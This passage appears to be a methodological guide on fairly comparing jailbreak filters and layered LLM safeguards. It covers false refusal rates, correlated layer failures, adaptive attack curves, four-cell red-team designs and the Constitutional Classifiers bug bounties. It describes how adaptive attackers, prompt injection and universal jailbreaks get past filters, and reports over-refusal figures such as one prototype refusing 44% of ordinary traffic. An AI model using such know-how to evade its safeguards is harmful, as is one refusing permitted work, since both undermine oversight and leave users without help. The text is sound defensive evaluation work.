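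*HoloAegis* (2026), a paper on a new filter, corrects this mistake in its second version. The first version compared the filter with averages from other papers. In the second, the researchers say those averages are not comparable and replace them with their own tests of two competing filters, ShieldGemma-2B and WildGuard-7B, on one fixed test set. They also remeasure baselines that had no record of the original run.

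The judge also has to be the same for both filters. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports an extreme case of how much judges can differ. One automated judge flagged 3 of 1,040 responses to a suffix attack, and none of those 3 were among the 48 labeled as successful. It looked for toxic language, which harmful instructions rarely contain. The attack's success rate would be 0.3% according to the judge and 4.6% according to the labels.

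The date of a baseline test matters because companies update their services. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reports using the default model of OpenAI's moderation service in May 2026. A tester who calls the default model a year later may get a different one. The developer should therefore run the old and new filters in the same period, with the old one set up as it is in the product.

Running the old filter twice is also worthwhile. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts through their safeguards a second time, 6.3% of the responses changed, even though the model always picked its most likely next word. Two words were sometimes almost equally likely, and tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic determined which one it picked. If two runs of the old filter give different results on 3% of attacks, and the old and new filters differ on 4%, most of the differences between the filters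 are probably noise.

### Equal rates of false refusals

A developer can make almost any filter look more secure by having it block more requests. Most filters give each request a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. A trade-off curve shows the share of attacks and the share of harmless requests blocked at every threshold. The table shows three points on the curves of two invented filters.

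| False refusals | Old filter lets through | New filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% of attacks | 14% of attacks |
| 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 3% | 3% | 4% |

If the old filter runs at 1% false refusals and the developer tests the new one at 3%, the attack success rate falls from 5% to 4%. But at equal false refusal rates, the new filter is worse in every row. Users would complain about the extra refusals, and the developer would raise the new filter's threshold until false refusals fell to 1%. The attack success rate would then rise to 9%, at a setting nobody had tested.

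Researchers often summarize the whole curve in one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on plain requests to Vicuna. But all 300 fluent attacks scored below the probe's actual threshold, so it blocked none of them. Two filters' curves can also cross, so the developer has to compare the filters near the threshold it will use.

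Default thresholds are a poor basis for comparing filters. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) tested five production classifiers from five vendors on harmless rewordings of 150 harmless requests from two public test sets. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the rewordings.

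Punjabi then recalibrated the classifiers. A harmless request's score should be equally likely to rank anywhere among the scores of its rewordings, so a threshold based on that rank limits false alarms to a chosen rate. With the new thresholds, the classifiers rejected 11% to 23% of harmless content. Their detection rate on a public set of harmful requests fell from 36–100% to 10–42%, because much of their apparent security had come from flagging harmful and harmless requests alike. Four of the five detected only 10% to 14%, so they flagged harmful requests about as often as harmless ones.

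Punjabi's harmless requests came from test sets that researchers built to provoke false refusals, so the percentages are much higher than a company would see in ordinary traffic. The choice of harmless requests can also decide whether two filters look equal. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of their two Vicuna probes to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, then tried them on other harmless requests:

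| Harmless requests | Middle-layer probe blocks | Early-layer probe blocks |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Harmless half of the jailbreak test set | 26% | 7% |
| Requests that sound harmful | 15% | 1% |

A developer that tested the probes only on general instructions would conclude that they had nearly equal rates of false refusals. Developers should match the filters' false refusal rates on requests from the people who will use the product, and separately on requests from groups whose work resembles an attack.

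*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) covers 2,390 interactions from a competition in which students defend live computer systems. Models refused 12.2% of these legitimate requests overall, but 43.8% of those about making systems harder to break into and none of those about analysing logs. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload". A new filter could keep the average at 12.2% while refusing many more requests in one of these tasks.

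Some public tests already report both kinds of error. Scale Labs' *Fortress* pairs each of its 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one and gives every model a risk score and an over-refusal score. But the ranking uses only the risk score and shows the over-refusal score in parentheses, so a model can still move up by refusing more. Wang and colleagues judge filters on security, usefulness and efficiency together, which is closer to the decision a developer faces.

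Matching false refusal rates is harder when a design has no single threshold to adjust, as with a model trained to give safe completions. The developer then has to report both the false refusal rate and the attack success rate, and argue that any loss in one is worth the gain in the other. If the replacement is meant to reduce false refusals, the developer needs two comparisons. It should compare the filters at equal false refusal rates to learn which better distinguishes attacks from harmless requests, and again at the threshold it plans to use to learn whether the product stays within the margin.

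### Drift over several replacements

A developer can pass all of these tests and still become much less secure over time. Suppose it replaces its filter five times, and each new filter is allowed to be up to 2 percentage points worse than the one before. If every replacement uses nearly the whole allowance, the attack success rate will rise from 5% to almost 15%, though no single report will show a loss of more than 2 points. Medical statisticians call the same problem biocreep.

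Relative margins don't prevent filters from getting worse over successive replacements. If each filter may let through up to 1.5 times as many attacks as its predecessor, the rate of successful attacks can grow by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6, in five replacements.

Dividing the allowance among the replacements would work but would require many more attacks. With five replacements and a total allowance of 2 points, each margin would be 0.4 points, and a test with separate attacks would need about 46,600 attacks per filter instead of 1,860. Testers can use fewer attacks by keeping the original filter as a fixed reference and comparing every replacement with it, always using the same 2-point margin. In the earlier example with 785 shared attacks, also testing the original filter and the system with no filter increases the total from 1,570 runs to 3,140.

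The old filter can't always be moved to a new model. If the filter is a probe, for instance, the developer would have to retrain it, which would make it a different filter. The developer can instead keep the old model and its filter running in a test environment and run the current attacks against that whole system.

A fixed baseline can also become too easy to match. If attackers learn to get past the old filter, the new one could be no worse and still offer little protection. The developer therefore also needs an upper limit on the success rate of attacks against the new filter.

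### How layers fail together

The filter being replaced is usually one of several layers, and a new filter that misses fewer attacks can still let more through the whole system. Suppose the publisher of the detective novel has one filter that blocks questions about the culprit and another that blocks answers containing the culprit's name. The old question filter misses 10% of attacks, but these are mostly blunt questions whose answers name the gardener, so the answer filter blocks them. A new question filter misses only 8%, but these are mostly roundabout questions whose answers describe the gardener without naming him, so more attacks get past both filters.

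For two layers that see the same inputs, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that each lets through, and ρ the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If the old question filter and the answer filter each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, ρ is 0 and 1% of attacks get past both. If the new question filter misses 8% but its failures have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the answer filter, the share that gets past both is 0.008 + 0.5 × 0.081, or about 4.9%. Switching to the new filter would then let almost five times as many attacks past the pair, even though it misses fewer on its own.

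Measuring ρ is difficult because two layers can seem to share weaknesses when they don't. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard with its own prompts and compared which harmful goals the attacks reached. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two separate runs of the attack on the model with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, because some goals were easier to reach than others. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not good evidence of shared weaknesses.

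Using the formula requires recording both layers' failures on the same prompts. In a test of 800 prompts on Vicuna, the failures of the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1. This was because neither blocked any of the prompts, so every response was the model's own, and not because they shared a subtle blind spot. The researchers could tell only because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard, which they recommend for any test of this kind.

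Even if the tester runs identical prompts through each layer, the formula assumes that the layers work in parallel. In a real product they often work in sequence, and one layer can change what the next one receives. The tester therefore has to attack the whole product to find out what attackers can achieve against it.

### Testing the assembled system

Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for several combinations on Vicuna. They predicted each combination's attack success rate by counting the goals on which every layer had failed when attacked alone, then attacked the combination itself. In the table, the priming prompt is an instruction that encourages the model to refuse.

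| Layers | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and unusual-text check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Unusual-text check and perturbation method | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Every prediction was too low. No pair of layers outperformed its stronger layer alone, so the second layer added overhead without measurably improving security. Combining six layers did help, but by 7 points instead of the predicted 17.

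Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between the layers, but randomness in the attack could explain much of them. With no safeguard, the search succeeded on about 74% of goals, and the results of separate runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, two runs would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or 67% of goals. Combining two runs in this way would therefore predict a success rate 7 points below the actual 74%, even with no safeguard present. The gaps for the four pairs were similar, at 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, a developer that combines separate tests in this way will overestimate its system's security.

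The evidence for interaction is much stronger for false refusals, because the harmless prompts involved no search and gave the same results in all three runs. The predicted refusal rate was 60%, counting every harmless prompt that at least one of the seven layers refused alone. The assembled system refused 83 of the 100 prompts, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. The priming prompt and the perturbation method both change what the model does with a request, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the predicted rate was 90%, and the assembled system refused all but two.

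Few companies would sell a product that refused 83% of harmless requests, and both the model and the combination of layers were unusual. But a developer that replaces one layer can't assume the others will behave as before. A new filter might pass its own test of false refusals and still make the whole system refuse more harmless requests.

What the system does after a filter fires also affects the outcome. *False Floors* examines agents that encounter planted instructions. With no defence, harm occurred in 0.4% of episodes when the agent flagged the planted content and in 63% when it did not. A defence that relies on the flag seems nearly perfect if the tester counts only flagged episodes. The result for the whole system depends on how often the agent fails to flag planted content and on which fallback takes over after a flag. Two filters with identical detection scores can therefore give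 different protection if one stops the answer and the other passes the request to a weaker model that can still give a harmful answer.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that scores for a model's outputs on fixed inputs are not enough to support claims about a system in use. The same reasoning applies to a filter. A better score supports only the claim that the filter improved on that test, so claims about the whole product require testing the product itself.

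Tests of the whole system are rare in published research. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of models offered as online services, found none that evaluated how protections at different layers work together. Only 15 of the 50 studies of defences included a service in production, compared with 45 of the 70 studies that attacked or measured systems. The developer of a commercial product can replace one of its layers, which outside researchers can rarely do.

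The developer should attack the complete system twice, once with the old filter and once with the new one, keeping the other layers, their settings and their order as they are in production. It should also send the harmless requests through both versions.

A very strong layer can hide the effect of changing another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full system let through 2.3% of attacks, and its guard model alone let through 3%, so disabling any of the other six layers would barely have changed the result. The researchers therefore also tested the system without the guard model, so that differences between the remaining layers could be visible. A developer that keeps a filter as a backup for a stronger one needs the same test, because the backup matters only when an attack has got past the stronger filter.

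## Tests by attackers who adapt to the filter

A fixed test uses each attack only once, whereas a real attacker who is blocked looks at the response and tries something else. Fixed test sets also tend to favor a new filter, because most of the attacks in them became known by getting past older defences.

Suppose readers have spent two years finding questions that get past the publisher's old question filter, and the publisher uses those questions as a test set. The old filter is bound to do badly on it. The new filter, which searches answers for the culprit's name, blocks most of the questions because readers had no reason to avoid answers that included it. The new filter therefore looks much more secure on the day of the switch, but readers start looking for its weaknesses the next day.

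*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge do not explain the result.

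*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) compares attacks chosen without regard to the defence with attacks chosen to withstand it. On Gemma 3, an open model from Google, the risk was at most 0.57 with attacks chosen without regard to the defence and at least 0.85 with those chosen to withstand it. On Qwen 3.8, the risk stayed below 0.05 with both, and the attacks chosen to withstand the defence did better only at the largest of three search budgets.

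### Giving both filters the same test

An adaptive test is fair if the attackers have the same knowledge, number of queries, time and starting material against both filters.

Attackers should know as much about one filter as about the other. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's parameters and internal states, those who see the probabilities behind each answer, and those who see only the answer. The tester should give attackers the same level of access for both filters and an equally full description of each. Making the descriptions equally full takes some care, because the people who know the new filter best are usually the ones who built it and want it to pass.

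*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attack techniques the same number of queries, on the grounds that real attackers pay for queries and risk detection if they repeat suspicious ones. The test report also has to state this number. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that one well-known attack may run for 500 steps while another may alter a request once, but an ordinary success rate doesn't show this difference.

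Testers need time to adjust their attack software to the new filter. If a tester has spent months tuning a program against the old filter, running it unchanged on the new one tests very little. Nasr and colleagues criticize published evaluations for using general-purpose attack programs without adjusting them to the defense being tested.

The prompts a search starts from can make the test harder for one filter than another, even when the query limits match. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a safeguard from prompts that had already worked on the model without one, so these searches got more total effort than the search against the unprotected model. This is one reason attacks succeeded slightly more often with one safeguard (75%) than with none (74%). A developer replacing a filter can start the searches against the old and new filters from the same plain requests, then repeat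 them from the same collection of known jailbreaks.

### Success as a curve

The result of an adaptive test is a curve that shows how the attack success rate grows with effort. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, describe a simple way to draw one. For each goal, the tester records T, the number of the first query that obtains harmful help. The success rate at a budget of B queries is

share of goals with T ≤ B.

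Each response the attacker receives counts as one query, even if several arrive together. A single run up to the largest query budget also gives the attack success rate at every smaller budget.

He and colleagues used these curves to compare attacks and found that the ranking depended on the number of queries allowed. On 200 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the TAP attack succeeded on 60.5% within five queries and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. A tester should therefore run several attacks against a filter and judge it, at each query budget, by the attack that succeeds most often.

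Curves for two filters can also cross, or start together and then separate, as with the earlier filters A, which fails at random, and B, which always fails on the same goals. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had received extra safety training. The researchers ran three kinds of attack on 200 requests, with up to ten queries each, and repeated everything ten times.

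| Attack | Original model, success within ten queries | Safety-trained version, success within ten queries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 86% | 83% |
| Revision by an attacking model | 98% | 75% |
| Search using the model's internal calculations | 36% | 67% |

Against the attacking model, the original was more secure when the attacker used little computing power, but the safety-trained version was more secure when it used more, so a short test would have favored the original. The search that uses the model's internal calculations produced the opposite ranking at every level of computing power, but only people with a copy of the model can run it. The other two attacks are more relevant to a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

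An attack's success rate on one attempt is a poor guide to its success rate over several. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38% (1 − 0.969^15).

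According to VentureBeat, a similar test of Claude Opus 4.6 in one setting found that, without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate rises more slowly because some goals are much harder than others, so the developer has to measure it over many attempts instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

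To decide from the curves whether the new filter passes, the developer can fix a few budgets in advance, such as 1, 10 and 100 queries, and require non-inferiority at each. As with separate tests for attack categories, the developer then needs a larger sample to give a good filter a fair chance of passing, but a bad filter is no more likely to pass.

### Four cells

A developer that has run an adaptive test against the old filter may be misled if it only reuses the successful attacks on the new one. The four-cell design avoids this problem by having the tester develop one set of attacks against each filter, then run both sets on both filters.

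Suppose two filters are equally secure but have different weak spots. Each lets through 30% of the attacks that were aimed at it and 5% of those aimed at the other:

| | Old filter lets through | New filter lets through |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks developed against the old filter** | 30% | 5% |
| **Attacks developed against the new filter** | 5% | 30% |

If the developer tested only with the first set of attacks, it would report that the new filter lets through a sixth as many attacks as the old one. The fair comparison is between the two 30% rates, because each is for a filter facing attackers who have studied it.

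One of the 5% rates predicts how well existing jailbreaks will work on the day of the switch. The other shows whether the attacks on the new filter exploit a weakness that the old one lacked. If those attacks had also beaten the old filter 30% of the time, the attackers would have found a better attack rather than a weakness specific to the new filter, and the developer should try again to break the old filter before concluding that the new one is weaker.

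Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the prompts from each of their searches on all of their safeguards, which makes it possible to fill in the four cells with real results. Suppose a developer wants to replace the perturbation method with the middle-layer probe. On Vicuna, with 100 prompts from each search, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| | Perturbation method | Middle-layer probe | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
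| **Prompts developed against the perturbation method** | 60% | 59% | 74% |
| **Prompts developed against the probe** | 49% | 73% | 73% |

The safeguards look equal on the first set of prompts. On the second set, the probe gives no protection, and the perturbation method stops about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. When attackers adapt to each safeguard, the rates are 60% and 73%.

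The effect is unusually clear in this pair. Four of the seven safeguards hardly changed Vicuna's responses to attacks, so it made little difference which of them a search had targeted. The table also covers only one run of each search. Over three runs, the rates for the two safeguards against their own attackers were 65% and 73%, a smaller gap than in the table.

### How much one run can show

Automated searches involve chance, so two runs of the same search do not succeed on the same goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed's repeated runs against Vicuna with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. Two sets of verdicts on identical responses had a correlation of 0.93, so most of the disagreement between runs came from the search and not from the judge.

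With a correlation of 0.62, the two runs would agree on about 85% of goals, not 62%. Each run succeeded on about 74% of goals and, by the earlier calculation, both would succeed on about 67%. Only the first run would succeed on about 7%, and only the second on another 7%. A tester who unknowingly attacked the same system twice would therefore find about 15 discordant pairs in 100 goals.

The standard error of the difference between two such runs is √(0.146 / 100), or 3.8 percentage points. A gap of 7 points between two filters, each attacked once on 100 goals, could easily be due to chance. The sample-size formula gives about 2,860 searches per filter, or 29 runs on each of the 100 goals, to support a margin of 2 points with 80% power. Filters that let through fewer attacks need fewer runs, because fewer goals can change from one run to the next.

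Two runs are not always enough to estimate how well runs agree, either. On Llama 2, where the search succeeded on only about 15% of goals, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50. A third run's correlations with those two were 0.24 and 0.17, and its results overturned a conclusion the researchers would have drawn from the first two.

The runs must also be independent. In an earlier version of the study, searches against different safeguards used the same sequence of random numbers. If neither of two safeguards blocked anything or changed the model's responses, both searches followed the same path, which made the safeguards seem to share weaknesses. A developer that made this mistake with two filters could in effect run one test twice and conclude that the filters were equally secure.

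### A second kind of search

Repeating a search shows how much its results vary but not what a different search would find, so Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked every safeguard again with an automated search that works on a different principle. It evaluated a median of 24 candidate prompts per goal, while the first search used 720. The table shows the success rates on Vicuna in 300 attempts.

| Safeguard | First search | Second search |
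|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Perturbation method | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model had been the one strong safeguard. Attacks succeeded against it more often under the second search (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 23.8%) than under the first (1.6% to 5.6%). The second search's small budget may explain why it did worse against everything else, but not why it did better against the guard model.

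About 81% of attempts under the second search failed against the guard model, compared with 78% with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% as evidence that the guard model is not useless, but most of those failures are weak evidence of its effect because nearly as many attempts failed without it. The priming prompt, which had no measurable effect on the first search, did best against the second.

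The two searches lead to opposite conclusions about whether the priming prompt or the guard model is better, but a real attacker can use both. At least one of the searches succeeded in 227 of the 300 attempts against the priming prompt and in 64 of the 300 against the guard model. The guard model is still much better, but it fails against this attacker 21% of the time, seven times the rate measured with the first search alone.

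For the same reason, a search that finds nothing does not show that a filter is unbreakable. All 300 attempts with the first search failed against the seven combined safeguards on Llama 2. Alotaibi and Ahmed report finding no successful attack within the stated search budget. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the attack's success rate, but it would apply only to that search and budget.

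### What a refusal reveals and what it costs

Attackers adapt by learning from failed attempts, and refusal designs differ in how much they reveal. A visible block shows the attacker that the filter stopped the attempt. If the block message names a category, the attacker also learns what kind of content triggered the filter. If the system silently switches to a weaker model instead, the attacker may not know whether a poor answer comes from a filter or from the model's limits.

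A refusal from Anthropic's interface for software developers normally comes with a category, such as biology or cybersecurity, and if another model takes over, the response includes that model's name. Hiding this information would also affect honest developers, who need it to handle refusals properly.

Designs also differ in whether a failed attempt costs the attacker money. Anthropic charges for some refused requests even when the user receives no answer, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. As of September 2026, it charged for refusals about biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of the model's reasoning, where it finds few false refusals. Requests refused for cybersecurity reasons before any output were free, but every refused request counted towards the user's rate limit.

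Uninformative refusals may have weakened one of the automated attacks tested by He et al. The attack, which chooses its next approach from the model's responses, succeeded within 100 queries on about 90% of requests to two Llama models, but on only 38.5% and 16.0% of requests to two of OpenAI's open models. He et al. suggest that the OpenAI models' very uniform refusals gave the attack little information. A set of eight fixed templates succeeded on 84% to 96% of requests, depending on the model, so a test with those templates would have shown a much smaller difference between the models. Another automated attack succeeded on at least 97% of requests to each model, so uniform refusals do not protect against all attacks.

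A small difference in what attackers learn from a filter can greatly change their chance of success over many attempts. Suppose two filters each let through 2% of first attempts, so a fixed test would rate them equal. Attackers learn nothing useful from the old one, so their chance stays at 2%. They learn enough from the new one to raise it to 4% on every later attempt. If attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 tries has a 64% chance of getting at least one attack through the old filter (1 − 0.98^50) and an 87% chance with the new one (1 − 0.98 × 0.96^49).

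Giving attackers full information about both filters keeps their knowledge equal, but it also prevents the test from detecting differences in what the products reveal. The developer should therefore run the adaptive test twice. In the first test, the attackers know everything about both filters. In the second, they use each product as a customer would, with its real notices, delays, charges and limits.

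The second test needs careful records. When a request to Anthropic's interface falls back to another model, later requests in that conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. A tester who overlooked this would judge the first model's filter partly on attempts that model never received.

### When every filter eventually fails

An adaptive test might not be able to rank two filters if the attackers have enough resources to break almost any defence. With unlimited effort, both success rates approach 100%, so the difference between them disappears. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each of the 12 defences was effective, not how hard it was to break. They do not claim to rank the defences, and they warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across them.

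Tests should compare the filters at stated levels of attacker effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this idea from computer security, where engineers describe a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. In their example, two models receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. The attack success rate after ten attempts is 100% for both, but the second model took ten times as many attempts to break.

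Testers can also read a work factor from the curve by fixing a success rate and finding the effort needed to reach it. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computing power needed to succeed on half of the requests. With fixed disguises, attackers succeeded within ten queries on 99% of requests to the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models and 94% of requests to the largest. Reaching 50% success took 8.2 trillion calculations on the smallest model and 22.8 trillion on the largest.

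Part of that increase is the computing needed to run a larger model, which an outside attacker does not pay for directly. He et al. prefer to count queries, because outsiders can't measure the computing inside a closed model and companies limit queries. For comparing two filters around the same commercial model, queries are the more useful unit. The tester can record the attacker's own computing separately.

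Choosing the budgets still requires judgement. If the company closes accounts after 20 flagged requests, a budget of 20 queries represents an attacker with one account, and larger budgets represent attackers who open several. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure just because breaking it takes a day on a cluster of processors, so the largest budget should be well above what a casual user would use.

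Even then, the curve describes the effort of an attacker who starts from scratch, not of one who copies a published jailbreak.

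## Human red teaming, bug bounties and the cost of a first break

An automated search tries only the kinds of attack its programmers thought of. People can invent others, so developers also hire red-teamers and run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. These tests record the hours spent and the breaks found, and testers often find no breaks in a good filter. Anthropic, for example, described a cheaper version of its Constitutional Classifiers as about as secure as a prototype that people had attacked for thousands of hours.

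### The prototype and the lighter version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty on the prototype. Anthropic received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted about 183 of them as active. Each tried to find a single technique that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automated judge found at least half as much harmful detail in it as in the answers of a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

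None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Anthropic's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours of red teaming is conservative. Sharma and colleagues estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the usage logs into short periods, counted every period in which a person sent a query, and chose the period length using the time that 69 participants reported spending.

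The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it. Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic attacks, which succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The lighter version increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 5,000. In its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote that the updated version "achieved similar robustness on synthetic evaluations".

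That claim rests on two different tests. The fall from 86% to 4.4% shows that the lighter classifiers were much better than none, but it doesn't show how they compared with the prototype, whose main result came from human red teaming. The lighter classifiers also covered only chemical weapons and protected a later release of the same model.

In their one direct comparison, Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' queries against the prototype and an improved version, which followed the same rules but refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. 0.5% of the queries obtained harmful help from the prototype, and even fewer succeeded against the improved version. However, the red-teamers had written the queries to beat the prototype and, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, had not targeted the improved version. The comparison therefore fills only the two cells of the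 four-cell design for attacks developed against the old filter. The queries were also a fairly weak test, since only about 16% obtained harmful help from a model with no safety training and no classifiers.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected version of Claude. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one for each level of the challenge. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work.

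Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's technique was borderline. The other two cleared the levels without a technique that met the contest's definition of universal.

Anthropic does not say which version of the classifiers the demonstration used, but the demonstration's subject matches the lighter one. If people attacked that version, then a classifier that scored well on synthetic attacks still had a universal jailbreak that the public could find within a week.

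The demonstration doesn't establish that the lighter version was weaker than the prototype, though. If people found universal jailbreaks at the same rate per hour against both, there was a 44% chance that a single one would turn up in the demonstration rather than the earlier bounty (3,700 / (3,700 + 4,720)). Four people answered every question in the demonstration and nobody did in the bounty, which is harder to explain by chance (0.44^4 is about 4%). But the demonstration had eight questions instead of ten, and participants could check their answers with an automated judge as they worked. For most of the bounty, participants got feedback once per report and could then resubmit it once.

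A filter that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic probably stops some attacks just because it refuses so much, and the lighter version lost that protection. The hours people spent attacking the prototype are therefore weak evidence about its replacement. To get comparable evidence, the developer needs people to attack the new version. Anthropic's later summary of the first generation gives the 86% and 4.4% figures and mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, but doesn't separate the prototype from later versions.

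### What zero breaks can show

The rule of three also works with hours in place of attacks. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, and nobody finds one in 3,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 / 3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. With the estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound is about one per 1,600 hours.

If nobody breaks either filter during testing, the results provide no information about the ratio of the two break rates. Suppose people would need an average of 100,000 hours to break the old filter and 5,000 hours to break the new one, which makes the new filter 20 times as easy to break. The chance that nobody breaks a filter in T hours is e^(−λT), where λ is the average number of breaks per hour. If a developer tests each filter for 3,000 hours, there is a 53% chance that nobody breaks either (e^(−0.03) × e^(−0.6)), in which case the developer will report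 identical results for both.

A developer can learn more by also counting partial breaks. In the prototype's bounty, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. Counting only complete breaks would discard all nine reports, although they show weaknesses in the filter.

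### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic counted partial breaks when it tested the successor. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked red-teamers to get answers to eight questions. They defined a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. They tested four systems: their own version of the old pair of classifiers, the exchange classifier, a two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers that uses less compute, and the final system with its probe.

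| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Cunningham and colleagues report the rates without intervals. The intervals in the table come from the standard method for rare events, which assumes that people find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate per query.

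The paper reports 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the old pair, although the published rates give a ratio of about 2.1. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of the queries sent to the two systems. If they were equally secure, it would be expected to have between three and four of the 15 vulnerabilities. It had two, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in four. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5, which would mean the old pair was twice as secure, to 19.

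Cunningham and colleagues also write that the cascade's rate "matches" the exchange classifier's, with less than a fifth of the compute. This is the kind of claim developers most often make about a filter that uses less compute. The two rates are almost identical, but they come from only seven vulnerabilities in total, so the cascade's true rate could be anywhere from about six times lower to ten times higher.

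The evidence that the newer designs are better as a group is stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If all the systems were equally secure, a difference at least this large in favor of the newer designs would occur about 4.5% of the time. The old pair also refused more ordinary traffic than any of the newer systems, so their lower vulnerability rates did not come from refusing more.

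A developer that wants to rule out an increase by a factor R needs roughly

2 × (2.80 / ln R)²

vulnerabilities against each filter, if the two are equally secure and the test is to have 80% power. Ruling out a doubling takes 33 against each. At the old pair's rate, finding 33 would take about 1.8 million queries on each filter, more than Cunningham and colleagues collected on all four systems together.

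The test conditions also changed between the four systems. The systems protected three different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because the classifiers largely determine security. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with scoring guides, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for less universal attacks. Questions can differ greatly in difficulty; in the prototype's bounty, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest. Better guidance probably helped people find vulnerabilities, while lower rewards may have discouraged them from reporting partial ones, so the net effect on the counts is unclear.

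Even the query count depends partly on the filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who just wanted free access to Claude. This could also have excluded a skilled attacker who rarely triggered the filter.

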